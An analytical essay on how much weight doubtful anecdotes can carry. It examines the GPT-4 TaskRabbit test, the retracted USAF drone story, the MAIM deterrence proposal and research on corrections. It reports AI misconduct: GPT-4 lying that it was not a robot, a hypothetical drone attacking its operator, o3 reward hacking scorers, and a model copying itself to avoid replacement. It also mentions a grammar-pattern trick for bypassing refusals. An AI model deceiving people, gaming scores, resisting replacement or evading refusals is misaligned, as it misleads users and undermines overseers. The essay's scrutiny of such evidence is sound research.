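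Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a system in 1962–63 to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An early report on the project describes a step that removed overall brightness from the images, which would have prevented the famous mistake. Nobody has established that this was the work Fredkin heard about, but if it was, the researchers had guarded against the error they are said to have made.

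Branwen concludes once that the story is "definitely not real as usually told" and elsewhere that it "probably never happened". The second verdict is safer. Kaufman points out that nobody has come forward to correct the story, but people rarely publicise their failed experiments, and secrecy could have hidden this one. The missing report is therefore weaker evidence against the story than the lack of any named witness, and weaker than the missing satellite records are against the pipeline explosion.

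A 2017 article tells a similar story about a network that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs and accidentally learned to look for snow. The original source contradicts this. The researchers had deliberately trained the network badly to test whether people could spot the fault using a new tool for explaining a program's answers, and almost all of them did.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card, a document about the model's risks and how testers had looked for them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had tested early versions to see whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help.

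OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes one of these tests in five short points. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asks for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asks whether it is a robot. The model reasons that it should not reveal that it is one and should make up an excuse. It tells the worker that it has a vision impairment, and "the human then provides the results".

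All of that happened, but a reader would never guess how much the researchers had contributed. The excerpt drew more attention than ARC had expected, so it published the transcript. Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* makes it possible to say who supplied each step:

| Step | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The task of hiring a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee | Researchers |
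| A TaskRabbit account, the fake name "Mary Brown", an email address and a debit card with $250 | Researchers |
| The job description, the offer of $20 and the choice of worker | GPT-4 |
| Clicking and typing on the website | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| The idea of going back to the worker for help with a CAPTCHA | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's plan to hand the puzzle to another copy of itself |
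| The message asking for that help | GPT-4 |
| The reasoning that it should hide being a robot | GPT-4 |
| The denial, and the claim of a vision impairment | GPT-4 |
| A five-star review and a 10% tip | GPT-4 |

The worker had already opened the account and solved one CAPTCHA when he asked about robots, with a laughing emoji. He solved another five minutes after the lie. The lie therefore wasn't why he started helping, though it may have kept him helping, and the transcript doesn't show whether he believed it. The CAPTCHA timed out before GPT-4 could submit his last answer, and the researcher stopped the test because he did not want to bother the worker again.

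The excuse was also less inventive than it looks. The researchers' prompt had told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs because it could not process images, which is close to having a "vision impairment". However, GPT-4 also wrote "No, I'm not a robot", which was false and which nobody had told it to write.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the story to a much larger audience. In *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human*, Harari (2024) asks whether GPT-4 could "manipulate a human in order to achieve its goal" and then describes it going to TaskRabbit, without mentioning that researchers had told it to hire someone. He also writes that the experimenters asked it to reason out loud when the worker became suspicious, but the transcript contains lines of reasoning throughout the test. The mistake is understandable, because his account closely follows the system card, which says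 that the model reasoned "when prompted to reason out loud".

Harari concludes that GPT-4 had the equivalent of a "theory of mind", an ability to work out how things look to somebody else. The transcript gives this some support, since the excuse fitted what the worker could and couldn't see. But a system trained on many complaints about CAPTCHAs from people with poor eyesight might have produced the same sentence without modeling this worker's beliefs. Researchers would need many varied conversations to tell these explanations apart.

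He also leaves out the result of the wider test. OpenAI reported, on the same pages as the TaskRabbit example, that ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it evaluated "ineffective" at replicating on their own. A reader who learned only about the lie would probably guess that GPT-4 had passed.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the GPT-4 episode under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". But researchers had written the goal into GPT-4's prompt. Anyone who uses that category to estimate how often AI systems pursue their own goals will therefore include a test in which the goal came from people.

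The story is also partly out of date. GPT-4 needed a person because it could not see the puzzle, but many AI systems no longer need one. *HLL* (2026) tested newer models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 70% of them on average, even when the web page contained distractions, though it still failed most of the time on some kinds.

### Quanta's criticism of the story

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* called Harari's version "wildly misleading". The essay quotes the prompt, the fake name and the researcher's hint, and traces his version to the GPT-4 system card. Its central criticism is right, because GPT-4 did not come up with the plan of hiring a human.

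But the essay needed correcting as well. On 14 April the magazine added a notice saying that it had "incorrectly characterized how humans guided the AI model", and changed the text. Even the corrected version has faults:

- It says that OpenAI's researchers set up the test, although it has just named ARC as the place where the experiment was run.
- It says that the AI "forgot what it was doing". In the transcript, GPT-4 had a plan, to delegate the puzzle to a copy of itself, and the researcher overruled it.
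- It never quotes the line "I should not reveal that I am a robot", which is the best evidence in the transcript that the false answer was more than a slip.

The omission matters because the essay explains the lie by calling chatbots "improv machines" and arguing that poor eyesight is a statistically likely reason for a woman named Mary Brown to be unable to solve a CAPTCHA. That might account for the excuse, but it accounts much less well for the line before it, which refers to a robot that needs a cover story. Harari left out what the researchers did, and Quanta Magazine left out the most incriminating thing the model wrote, and each omission helps the writer's own argument.

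The essay also suggests that companies publish alarming stories because such stories are good advertising. That could explain why the system card was so brief, but it is a guess about motive. It also fits poorly with the same section of the card, where OpenAI reported that the model had failed the larger test.

### The drone that attacked its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May 2023. The society published a summary, which The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* quotes at length. In Hamilton's account, an AI-controlled drone in a simulation earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. The drone killed the operator because it couldn't score when the operator refused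 permission. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

Hamilton was quoted as saying "We were training it in simulation" and "We trained the system", which a listener could hardly have taken as hypothetical. On 2 June, however, the society added a notice to its summary in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had "never run that experiment". An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

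Both had an obvious reason to say so, and the denial isn't conclusive. The War Zone pointed out that Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure simulation at one base. Full Fact could not verify which simulations had been run or find out where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). But the story's only source retracted it, and no log, colleague or second witness has turned up to support the original version, so there is no longer a reason to believe it.

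The story is also inconsistent if the drone needed a "yes" before each strike, because killing the operator would have ended its chances of scoring. It makes sense only if the drone could fire whenever nobody said "no". The War Zone asked at the time whether the drone was somehow able to rewrite its own rules. A designer could prevent the disaster by making silence mean "no", which is a more useful lesson than the one most people took from the story.

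Nobody seems to have measured how far the story and the correction each spread, but there are some clues. *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (Dillard, 2023) reports that a screenshot of Vice's headline, "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test", spread on Instagram. Vice later changed the headline, but the screenshot still showed the original. A fact check carried by Dunya News found people still posting the story after the clarification, one of them with the comment "Literally, Skynet", a reference to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (SeeCheck, 2023) reports that many Balkan outlets that had run the story did not report the correction.

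Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI…* says that readers and outlets "largely ignored" the correction. That is probably true of the general public, but it is an impression, not a count. The correction reached the society's own page, Vice's article and several fact-checkers within days, so anyone who then looked the story up before repeating it would have found the correction.

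### The defence that the lesson is true anyway

People who repeat a doubtful story often say that its truth doesn't matter. The programmer Neil Fraser wrote in 1998 that the tank story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem perfectly. When Hamilton withdrew his story, he similarly said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

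This defence is reasonable if the story is only an illustration and the teller says so, as when a physics teacher asks students to imagine a frictionless table. Hamilton's story would have been a good argument if he had introduced it as a thought experiment, because his audience could then have examined its assumptions, including the odd one about silence. He instead presented it as something that happened, which gave them a reason not to examine those assumptions.

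The defence fails when the story is used as evidence. Someone who asks whether neural networks really learn the wrong thing and is told the tank story has been given no evidence. If the lesson is true, there should be real cases the teller can use instead.

People also draw conclusions from an invented story that nobody meant to claim. The tank story implies that a network with this fault fails completely, that a test will expose the fault, and that a person looking at the photographs can see what went wrong. Real failures are often partial. In a 2011 experiment that Branwen cites, a program was trained to recognise cars in one collection of images, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 36% on another collection, a serious loss that still left it far from useless. Branwen worries that the story makes people complacent by suggesting that AI systems are toys whose mistakes are obvious and funny.

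Real cases can also reveal causes that nobody inventing a parable would have thought of. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich trained a program to identify 54 classes of insects. His student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. A map of which parts of each picture had influenced the answer showed that the program was identifying the classes by the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". He concluded that specimens should be photographed in random order even when there is no obvious reason to, which protects against causes that nobody has thought of.

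The drone story, too, had real substitutes long before Hamilton spoke. OpenAI had described a less dramatic case in which a program earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game and learned to go in circles hitting them, without ever finishing the race.

### Better evidence for the same lessons

Recent research offers a replacement for each story, though none of the replacements supports everything that the story seemed to.

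In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that language models can associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a topic. A model that has learned to answer questions like "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same pattern. They first produced the effect with artificial training data, so they knew its cause, and then found signs of it in existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also used it to get past some models' refusals of harmful requests. The study is far better evidence than the tank story that models can learn the wrong feature, because other people can inspect the models and repeat the tests. However, it does not show a system that looks perfect and then drops to chance.

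*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which people chatted by text with a human and an AI system for five minutes and then said which was which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time when the researchers gave it a character to play, and 36% of the time without one. This is stronger evidence that AI can fool people than the case of a single TaskRabbit worker, especially since the judges knew that one of the two was a machine. But the researchers had told the model to pass for human, so the TaskRabbit transcript is better evidence on whether a model will lie without being told to, even though it records only one lie.

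The team that ran the TaskRabbit test, now a separate organisation called METR, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) on models that gamed their objective by cheating at automatically scored programming and research tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but instead wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already calculated. Across one group of tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%), compared with 8 of 1,087 (under 1%) in another. METR suggested that the gap might be partly because the models could see the scoring code in the first group.

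METR's result supports Hamilton's claim that an AI system may pursue a high score in ways its designers did not want, but not the more frightening claim that such a system will attack the person supervising it. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 40, so a writer who quotes only one could make cheating sound either routine or negligible.

### The opposite mistake: dismissing staged tests

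The TaskRabbit test still has some value as evidence, despite the help GPT-4 had. It was staged, but so were all three of the replacement studies, and so are car crash tests. A staged test is evidence about what a system does under the test's conditions, and its relevance depends on how closely those conditions resemble the ones people are worried about.

How strongly the TaskRabbit test supports a claim about GPT-4 depends on the claim. One claim is that GPT-4 had a drive of its own to manipulate people. Suppose a model with such a drive would lie in that situation 95% of the time, and a model that merely wrote what a person named Mary Brown might plausibly say would lie 80% of the time. With these made-up figures, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and a reader who thought the claim 50% likely should move to about 54%. But the transcript alone is nearly enough to show that GPT-4 could write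 a believable lie, without a script, while carrying out a task for somebody.

The prompts matter even less if the worry is about criminals. A fraudster would also give the system a task, a fake name and a payment card, and would prompt it when it got stuck, so the researchers' help makes the test more realistic.

An essay in Quanta Magazine makes a similar criticism of Geoffrey Hinton, who told an audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The essay quotes instructions from a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". These instructions badly weaken Hinton's conclusion that "they want to survive like we do". However, Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, and the essay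 doesn't establish that this paragraph describes the test with those instructions.

Even if they do, a model that had a goal and found an obstacle in an email still took a drastic step to get around it. The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear AI systems tricking or destroying people to avoid shutdown, "unless, of course, we tell them to". That exception is large, because people constantly give AI systems goals, and some will write careless or extreme instructions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom the essay quotes as a sceptic, herself said that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

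The best way to find out how much a prompt contributed is to change it and run the test again. When Jones and Bergen removed the character from GPT-4.5's instructions, the share of people it fooled fell by half. ARC published one TaskRabbit conversation, so nobody can compare it with what GPT-4 would have told the worker if the prompt had left out "Mary Brown" or had asked it to be honest.

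## Deciding how much weight a thin precedent can bear

Nobody can rerun September 1983 with a different officer on duty, the way researchers can repeat a test of an AI system with different instructions. A writer who argues from history has to use the cases that exist, and often there is only one, or a few with poor records. A precedent this thin may still be worth citing, but the writer has to decide how far to rely on it.

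The Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May gave the best-known advice on weighing a precedent in *Thinking in Time* (1986), their book on how officials use and misuse history. They recommend writing down how a past event resembles the present situation and how it differs before drawing any lesson from it.

One example is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford agreed to offer every American a vaccine. More than 40 million people took it. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the programme in December after reports linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing nerve disease. The outbreak did resemble 1918 in that the virus passed from person to person and had killed a healthy young man. But it had not spread beyond the fort, and doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for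 the kind of pneumonia that killed many people in 1918.

### The procedure

Neustadt and May's two lists are the third step in a longer check:

1. State the claim in one sentence that could turn out to be false. "Sabotage works" is too vague to test. "Sabotage usually delays a rival's programme by more than a year" is specific enough.
2. Name the job that the case does for the claim, such as proving that something is possible or showing how often it happens.
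3. List the likenesses and differences, and mark the ones that the argument depends on.
4. Look for cases that point the other way, and spend as long on this as on finding the first case. Anyone who looked for a counterpart to Petrov would have found the Korean airliner in the same month.
5. Delete the case and read the argument again. If the conclusion is as well supported as before, the case was only decoration. If the conclusion collapses, the case needs the most thorough check of all.
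6. Replace the case if a better-documented one does the same job.
7. Word the claim to fit what is left, and put any doubt in the same clause as the claim. People who retold the pipeline story mostly dropped the doubts that earlier writers had put in a separate sentence.

### What a doubtful case adds

A reader who isn't sure that a story is true should move only part of the way that a true story would justify. Suppose the reader would give a general claim probability *p* without the story and probability *b* if the story were certainly true. If the chance that the story is true is *q*, then:

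new belief = *p* + *q* × (*b* − *p*)

Suppose a reader with no other evidence thinks it 50% likely that software can wreck industrial machinery. A real pipeline explosion caused by software would prove that it can, so *b* is 100%. If there is a 20% chance that the explosion happened as told, the reader should move from 50% to 60%. Someone who accepts the story without checking moves to 100%.

Now suppose the reader already knows about Stuxnet and is 99% sure of the claim. The pipeline story raises that to 99.2%, which is hardly worth the trouble of defending it. All of these numbers are invented, including the 20%:

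| Claim | Belief without the story | Belief if the story were certain | Belief if the story is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can wreck machinery, with no other evidence | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| The same claim, for a reader who knows about Stuxnet | 99% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Sabotage usually delays a rival's programme by more than a year | 30% | 45% | 33% |

In the last row, the claim would remain unproved even if the story were certainly true, because one success is weak evidence of what usually happens. Doubt about the story weakens that evidence further.

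Under the formula, a false story leaves readers as confident in the claim as they were before hearing it. That is usually right, but a reader who learns that someone searched hard for an example and found only a false one should become a little less confident.

Several doubtful cases can support a claim that something has happened at least once much better than one case can. If five stories each have a 20% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one is true. Five retellings of Thomas Reed's book give no more support than one, because they are all true or all false together.

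### A proposal that borrows from the Cold War

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, so rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to build one before it succeeded. The sabotage could range from covert interference in a model's training to attacks on data centres. Because every state would expect this, they conclude, none would dare to race ahead.

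They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by attacking first.

The proposal contains several claims, and readers have disagreed about which one they were arguing with. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates a prediction that rivals will behave this way from a recommendation that they should. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) He breaks the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives his own probability for each:

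1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China then carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The steps are not fully independent, as Delaney acknowledges, because China is more likely to attack if it expects the Americans to give way. His figure is a judgement, but listing the steps lets readers check which one each historical case supports.

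### What the nuclear parallel is for

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the proposal, uses nuclear history as a precedent. It says that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly "eventually gave way to the stability of MAD" and that AI may soon follow the same course. After critics attacked the comparison, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, called it "pedagogical" and said that the argument rests on features of AI itself.

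That would make MAD an illustration, and its mismatches with AI would hardly matter. But the same reply also uses MAD as evidence. When critics object that AI sabotage fails to meet the conditions that made MAD work, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAD succeeded even though its own assumptions were strained. That answer works only if MAD's record is a reason to expect deterrence to survive imperfect conditions, which would make MAD a precedent as well as an illustration.

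Cold War nuclear deterrence is a thin precedent because it rests mainly on one long rivalry and on the counterfactual claim that the superpowers would have fought without the threat of annihilation. That claim is plausible, but it has had serious opponents. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' satisfaction with their position would probably have kept the peace anyway.

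### Likenesses and differences

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, did almost exactly what Neustadt and May recommend. They listed seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work, and looked for each one in the AI proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja answered most of their points, directly or in replying to other critics:

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
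|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Progress is gradual, so no one step obviously calls for an attack | Fully automated AI research is a red line, and vague lines can also deter |
| Visible attacks | States could hide AI projects, and outsiders may misjudge how dangerous they are | Poor visibility endangers any race; inspections would help |
| Known attackers | AI could help attackers disguise themselves | Sabotage deters even if nobody knows who did it |
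| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear | The scheme doesn't depend on retaliation |
| Strikes that almost certainly succeed | Developers could rebuild data centres or move the work | Data centres are huge, hot and hard to bury, and chip supplies are fragile |
| Weapons that stay under control | AI might escape its makers | This gives other states another reason to intervene |
| Shared understanding of the rules | Governments don't yet think this way | MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

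Some of these differences don't matter to the argument. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about attribution fairly well. A government that expects its project to fail has a reason to hold back even if it would never find out who wrecked the project.

Their answer about retaliation is weaker. The victim might retaliate even if the saboteur does not need to. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that letting the United States build superintelligence was less dangerous than trying to stop it.

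Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, then all at RAND, criticised the AI proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr has since argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it "inverts the true logic" of MAD. In his account, the Cold War superpowers didn't attack each other because neither could strike first without facing retaliation. The AI proposal requires both sides to be constantly ready to strike first. If nuclear deterrence worked, it kept nuclear powers from attacking each other's territory, which is a reason to doubt that China would attack data centres in Virginia.

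### The critics' other objections

Rehman and his colleagues also doubted the threat was credible. As Mazarr restates their case, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to know when to attack. Each would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

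Another of their objections is that a state may have no reason to obey the threat. Obeying means giving up its AI programme. If sabotage would take away no more than that, the state loses nothing extra by defying the threat, and it has some chance of finishing first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. Rivals could reserve their most severe threats for the most dangerous methods, which would push developers towards safer ones. A state that ignored the warnings would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions. This answer is reasonable, but a threat that slows a race and makes it somewhat safer achieves less than the standoff the name MAIM suggests, in which nobody dares to race.

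The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, so it has no objection in principle to stopping dangerous projects by force. It still found the plan unlikely to work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the reasoning is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can't make a precise threat until it knows from inspections what the rival is doing. MIRI also thinks that fully automated research is too late a threshold, because the final stage could be very short. It would set the threshold at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to see.

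Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the final stage at months to years, long enough for rivals to respond. We can't check these projections against history, because no one has watched an AI project go through that stage.

### The cases that each side cites

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The conquest is well documented, but technology only partly explains it. The Spaniards also had many thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox devastated the Aztec capital before it fell. The comparison conveys how overwhelming superiority would feel to the losing side, but it is poor evidence that better technology alone would produce that superiority.

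The political scientist James Fearon makes a serious argument that advanced AI would not enable a disarming attack on a nuclear power (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). The attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it had never tested in reality. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off any network. If Fearon is right, China would have less to fear from American superintelligence, and less reason to sabotage it. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming attack could still start a war.

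Hendrycks and Khoja offer American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel than MAD. It is a better case, because a state attacked a technology programme before it succeeded. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them. Iran also kept enriching uranium for years after Stuxnet, despite repeated threats. The case is therefore good evidence that states will attack programmes they fear, but weak evidence that the threat of attack makes the other side stop.

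They also point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. They take this as a sign that vague threats can deter. That may be true, but the grid would also be intact if no rival had wanted to attack it, or if those that wanted to couldn't.

MIRI cites Stuxnet against the proposal, saying that the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. MIRI concludes that sabotage tends to slow a programme without stopping it, which fits the records from Natanz. The percentage is less certain than it looks, because the number of machines the worm broke is inferred. MIRI also mentions war games in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. It admits that this is a limited sample. The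 players were also inventing the effects of attacks that nobody has tried.

In Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Rehman uses the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, to show how hard it is to recognise a rival's breakthrough. He recounts that aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive particles from the explosion, and some senior American officials still refused to believe that their monopoly had ended. An AI breakthrough would leave no fallout to collect. This difference strengthens the argument, because if officials could doubt physical evidence of a nuclear explosion, they could more easily doubt a report about a rival's software. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same difficulty its main objection.

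### Better cases, and cases that point the other way

Researchers have collected the relevant events systematically, so nobody has to choose between these anecdotes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps assembled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. This is much better than a list of famous raids because it allows a comparison between the attacks that governments carried out and those they only considered.

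Their results partly support Hendrycks and his co-authors. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they would accept serious consequences to do it. Fear of retaliation and international condemnation restrained them less than earlier scholars had believed.

But the data concern countries trying to acquire nuclear weapons, and a saboteur of American or Chinese AI would be attacking a country that already has a large arsenal. There are few useful precedents for that, and the nearest ones are discouraging for the proposal. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

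Attacks can also backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and people often cite the raid as a success. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined weapons programme. That is disputed, but any plan for sabotaging AI projects should allow for the possibility.

The claim that states will attack data centres in some circumstances no longer needs an analogy, because Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. But Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a superintelligence, so the case is not evidence of whether a state would start a war for that purpose. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* addresses that harder question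 by setting out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely and applying them to AI.

### The argument without the Cold War

Much of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* would survive without any reference to MAD. States would still fear a rival with sole control of superintelligence and have reasons to spy on its projects and prepare attacks. Large data centres would still be easy to find. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that these points come from AI and from ordinary rivalry between states, and merely listing how AI differs from nuclear weapons does not refute them.

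Without the nuclear precedent, the expectation of stability would lose most of its support. Fear, motive and opportunity are enough to predict sabotage, but they are as compatible with war as with a standoff. Nuclear history is the reason to expect a standoff, and it is a weak one because the AI proposal lacks the secure retaliation that probably did most to make MAD stable.

Others draw the opposite advice from the same history. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes inspiration from the developments that stabilized the Cold War and recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr also wants to disperse and protect the industry, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. When one precedent supports both hardening data centres and leaving them exposed, the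 choice has to rest on other grounds, such as whether the protection would work and how rivals would react.

A version of the claim that fits the evidence is: "A state that sees a rival's AI project as a threat to its survival may well try to sabotage it, but nobody knows whether the threat of sabotage would prevent a race or start a war." This version is less comforting than the original, but it gives a government just as much reason to prepare.

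### Do stories persuade better than statistics?

Writers put up with thin precedents partly because they believe that stories persuade people and numbers don't. The experimental results are more complicated. In a typical experiment, researchers give two groups messages with the same conclusion, one supported by statistics and the other by one person's experience, and then measure what each group believes.

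Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss pooled the results of such experiments in a 1997 meta-analysis and found that statistics were somewhat more persuasive. In 2015 Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect on people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what they intended to do. A charity that wants donations may therefore be right to use stories, and a scientist who wants to correct a false belief may be right to use statistics.

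Traci Freling and colleagues pooled 61 studies in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020) and found another reason for the mixed results. Stories influenced people more than statistics did when people were emotionally involved, as with a severe threat or a danger to their own health, and less when they were not. Most of these experiments did not concern AI, but a catastrophe that might kill the reader is an extremely severe threat. Anecdotes about AI risk are therefore likely to be more influential than anecdotes about office software, so errors in them matter more.

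### Why a correction doesn't undo the damage

People can accept a correction and still reason from the mistake. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that someone had stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint and gas when asked what could have caused the explosions or the thick smoke.

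Giving people another explanation worked better than only withdrawing the first. When a later report said that investigators had found signs of arson, people relied much less on the closet to explain the fire. A correction alone leaves part of the event unexplained, and the discredited detail would still explain it.

Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants in 2020 and found that, on average, false information still had a small effect on people after it was corrected. But corrections worked less well if the false information came from a credible source, if people had heard it repeatedly, or if a long time had passed before the correction, all of which apply to the pipeline story.

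Corrections worked better when they came from the person who had spread the error. Colonel Hamilton withdrew the drone story himself, so this was about the best kind of correction available, but people still shared the story afterwards.

Someone correcting the pipeline story should apply Johnson and Seifert's result by giving listeners something true to remember in place of the explosion. For example, American intelligence did pass faulty technology to the Soviet Union.

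### Vividness against credibility

Defenders of vivid examples are right that most readers have no experience of an AI system escaping control, and that a sentence about "misaligned objectives" gives them nothing to picture. If a writer uses only abstractions, readers may conclude that the danger is abstract too. Zebregs's result also suggests that readers persuaded by statistics alone may not act.

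The opposing view is that a single exposed error can discredit a writer's whole case. A false example leaves the other evidence as it was, but readers can't check everything, and they are right to treat one error as a sign of others. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of writers are careful and get 2% of their stories wrong, while the other 20% are careless and get 30% wrong. Before checking any stories, a reader should expect about 8% of a writer's stories to be false. If the reader checks one and it is false, the chance that the writer is careless rises to 79%, and the chance that each of the writer's other stories is false rises to 24%, about three times the original estimate.

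An inaccurate anecdote should weaken only the claims that depend on the writer's word, not published experiments that others can repeat. In practice, critics often go further. The Quanta Magazine essay, for example, corrected exaggerated anecdotes and then dismissed most of the fear behind them. More accurate anecdotes would have made that dismissal harder.

The second view is stronger whenever a true example can make the same point, and one usually can. Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier, which learned to recognise bubbles, is as easy to picture as the tank detector and funnier. The story of OpenAI's boat going in circles to collect points needs no correction. A writer who uses an invented story instead loses credibility for no benefit.

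Some dangers, such as an AI taking over a country, have never happened, so a writer who wants readers to picture one has to invent an example. Research by Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) suggests that admitting the invention does little to weaken its effect. They gave people a disturbing story about a murder in a shopping mall, telling some that it was fact and others that it was fiction. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed people became or how far their beliefs shifted. Reading a murder story in a laboratory is very different from reading a policy argument, and the result is also troubling, because it means readers can be swayed by a story even when they are told it never happened. But it removes the main excuse for presenting a thought experiment as a real event.

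### Rewriting the three stories

The sentences on the left are typical of how people tell the pipeline, Petrov and Stuxnet stories. Those on the right make the strongest claim that the evidence allows:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "In 1982 the CIA blew up a Soviet gas pipeline with doctored software, and China could do the same to our AI systems." | "In the 1980s American intelligence passed doctored computer chips to the Soviet Union, according to an official who helped to plan the operation, and a rival could try the same with AI chips." |
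| "Stanislav Petrov saved the world in 1983 by overruling a computer, so we must always keep a human in the loop." | "In 1983 a Soviet computer reported an American missile attack with its highest reliability rating, and the officer on duty correctly judged it false. A machine built to fire on that warning alone would have launched nuclear missiles at the United States." |
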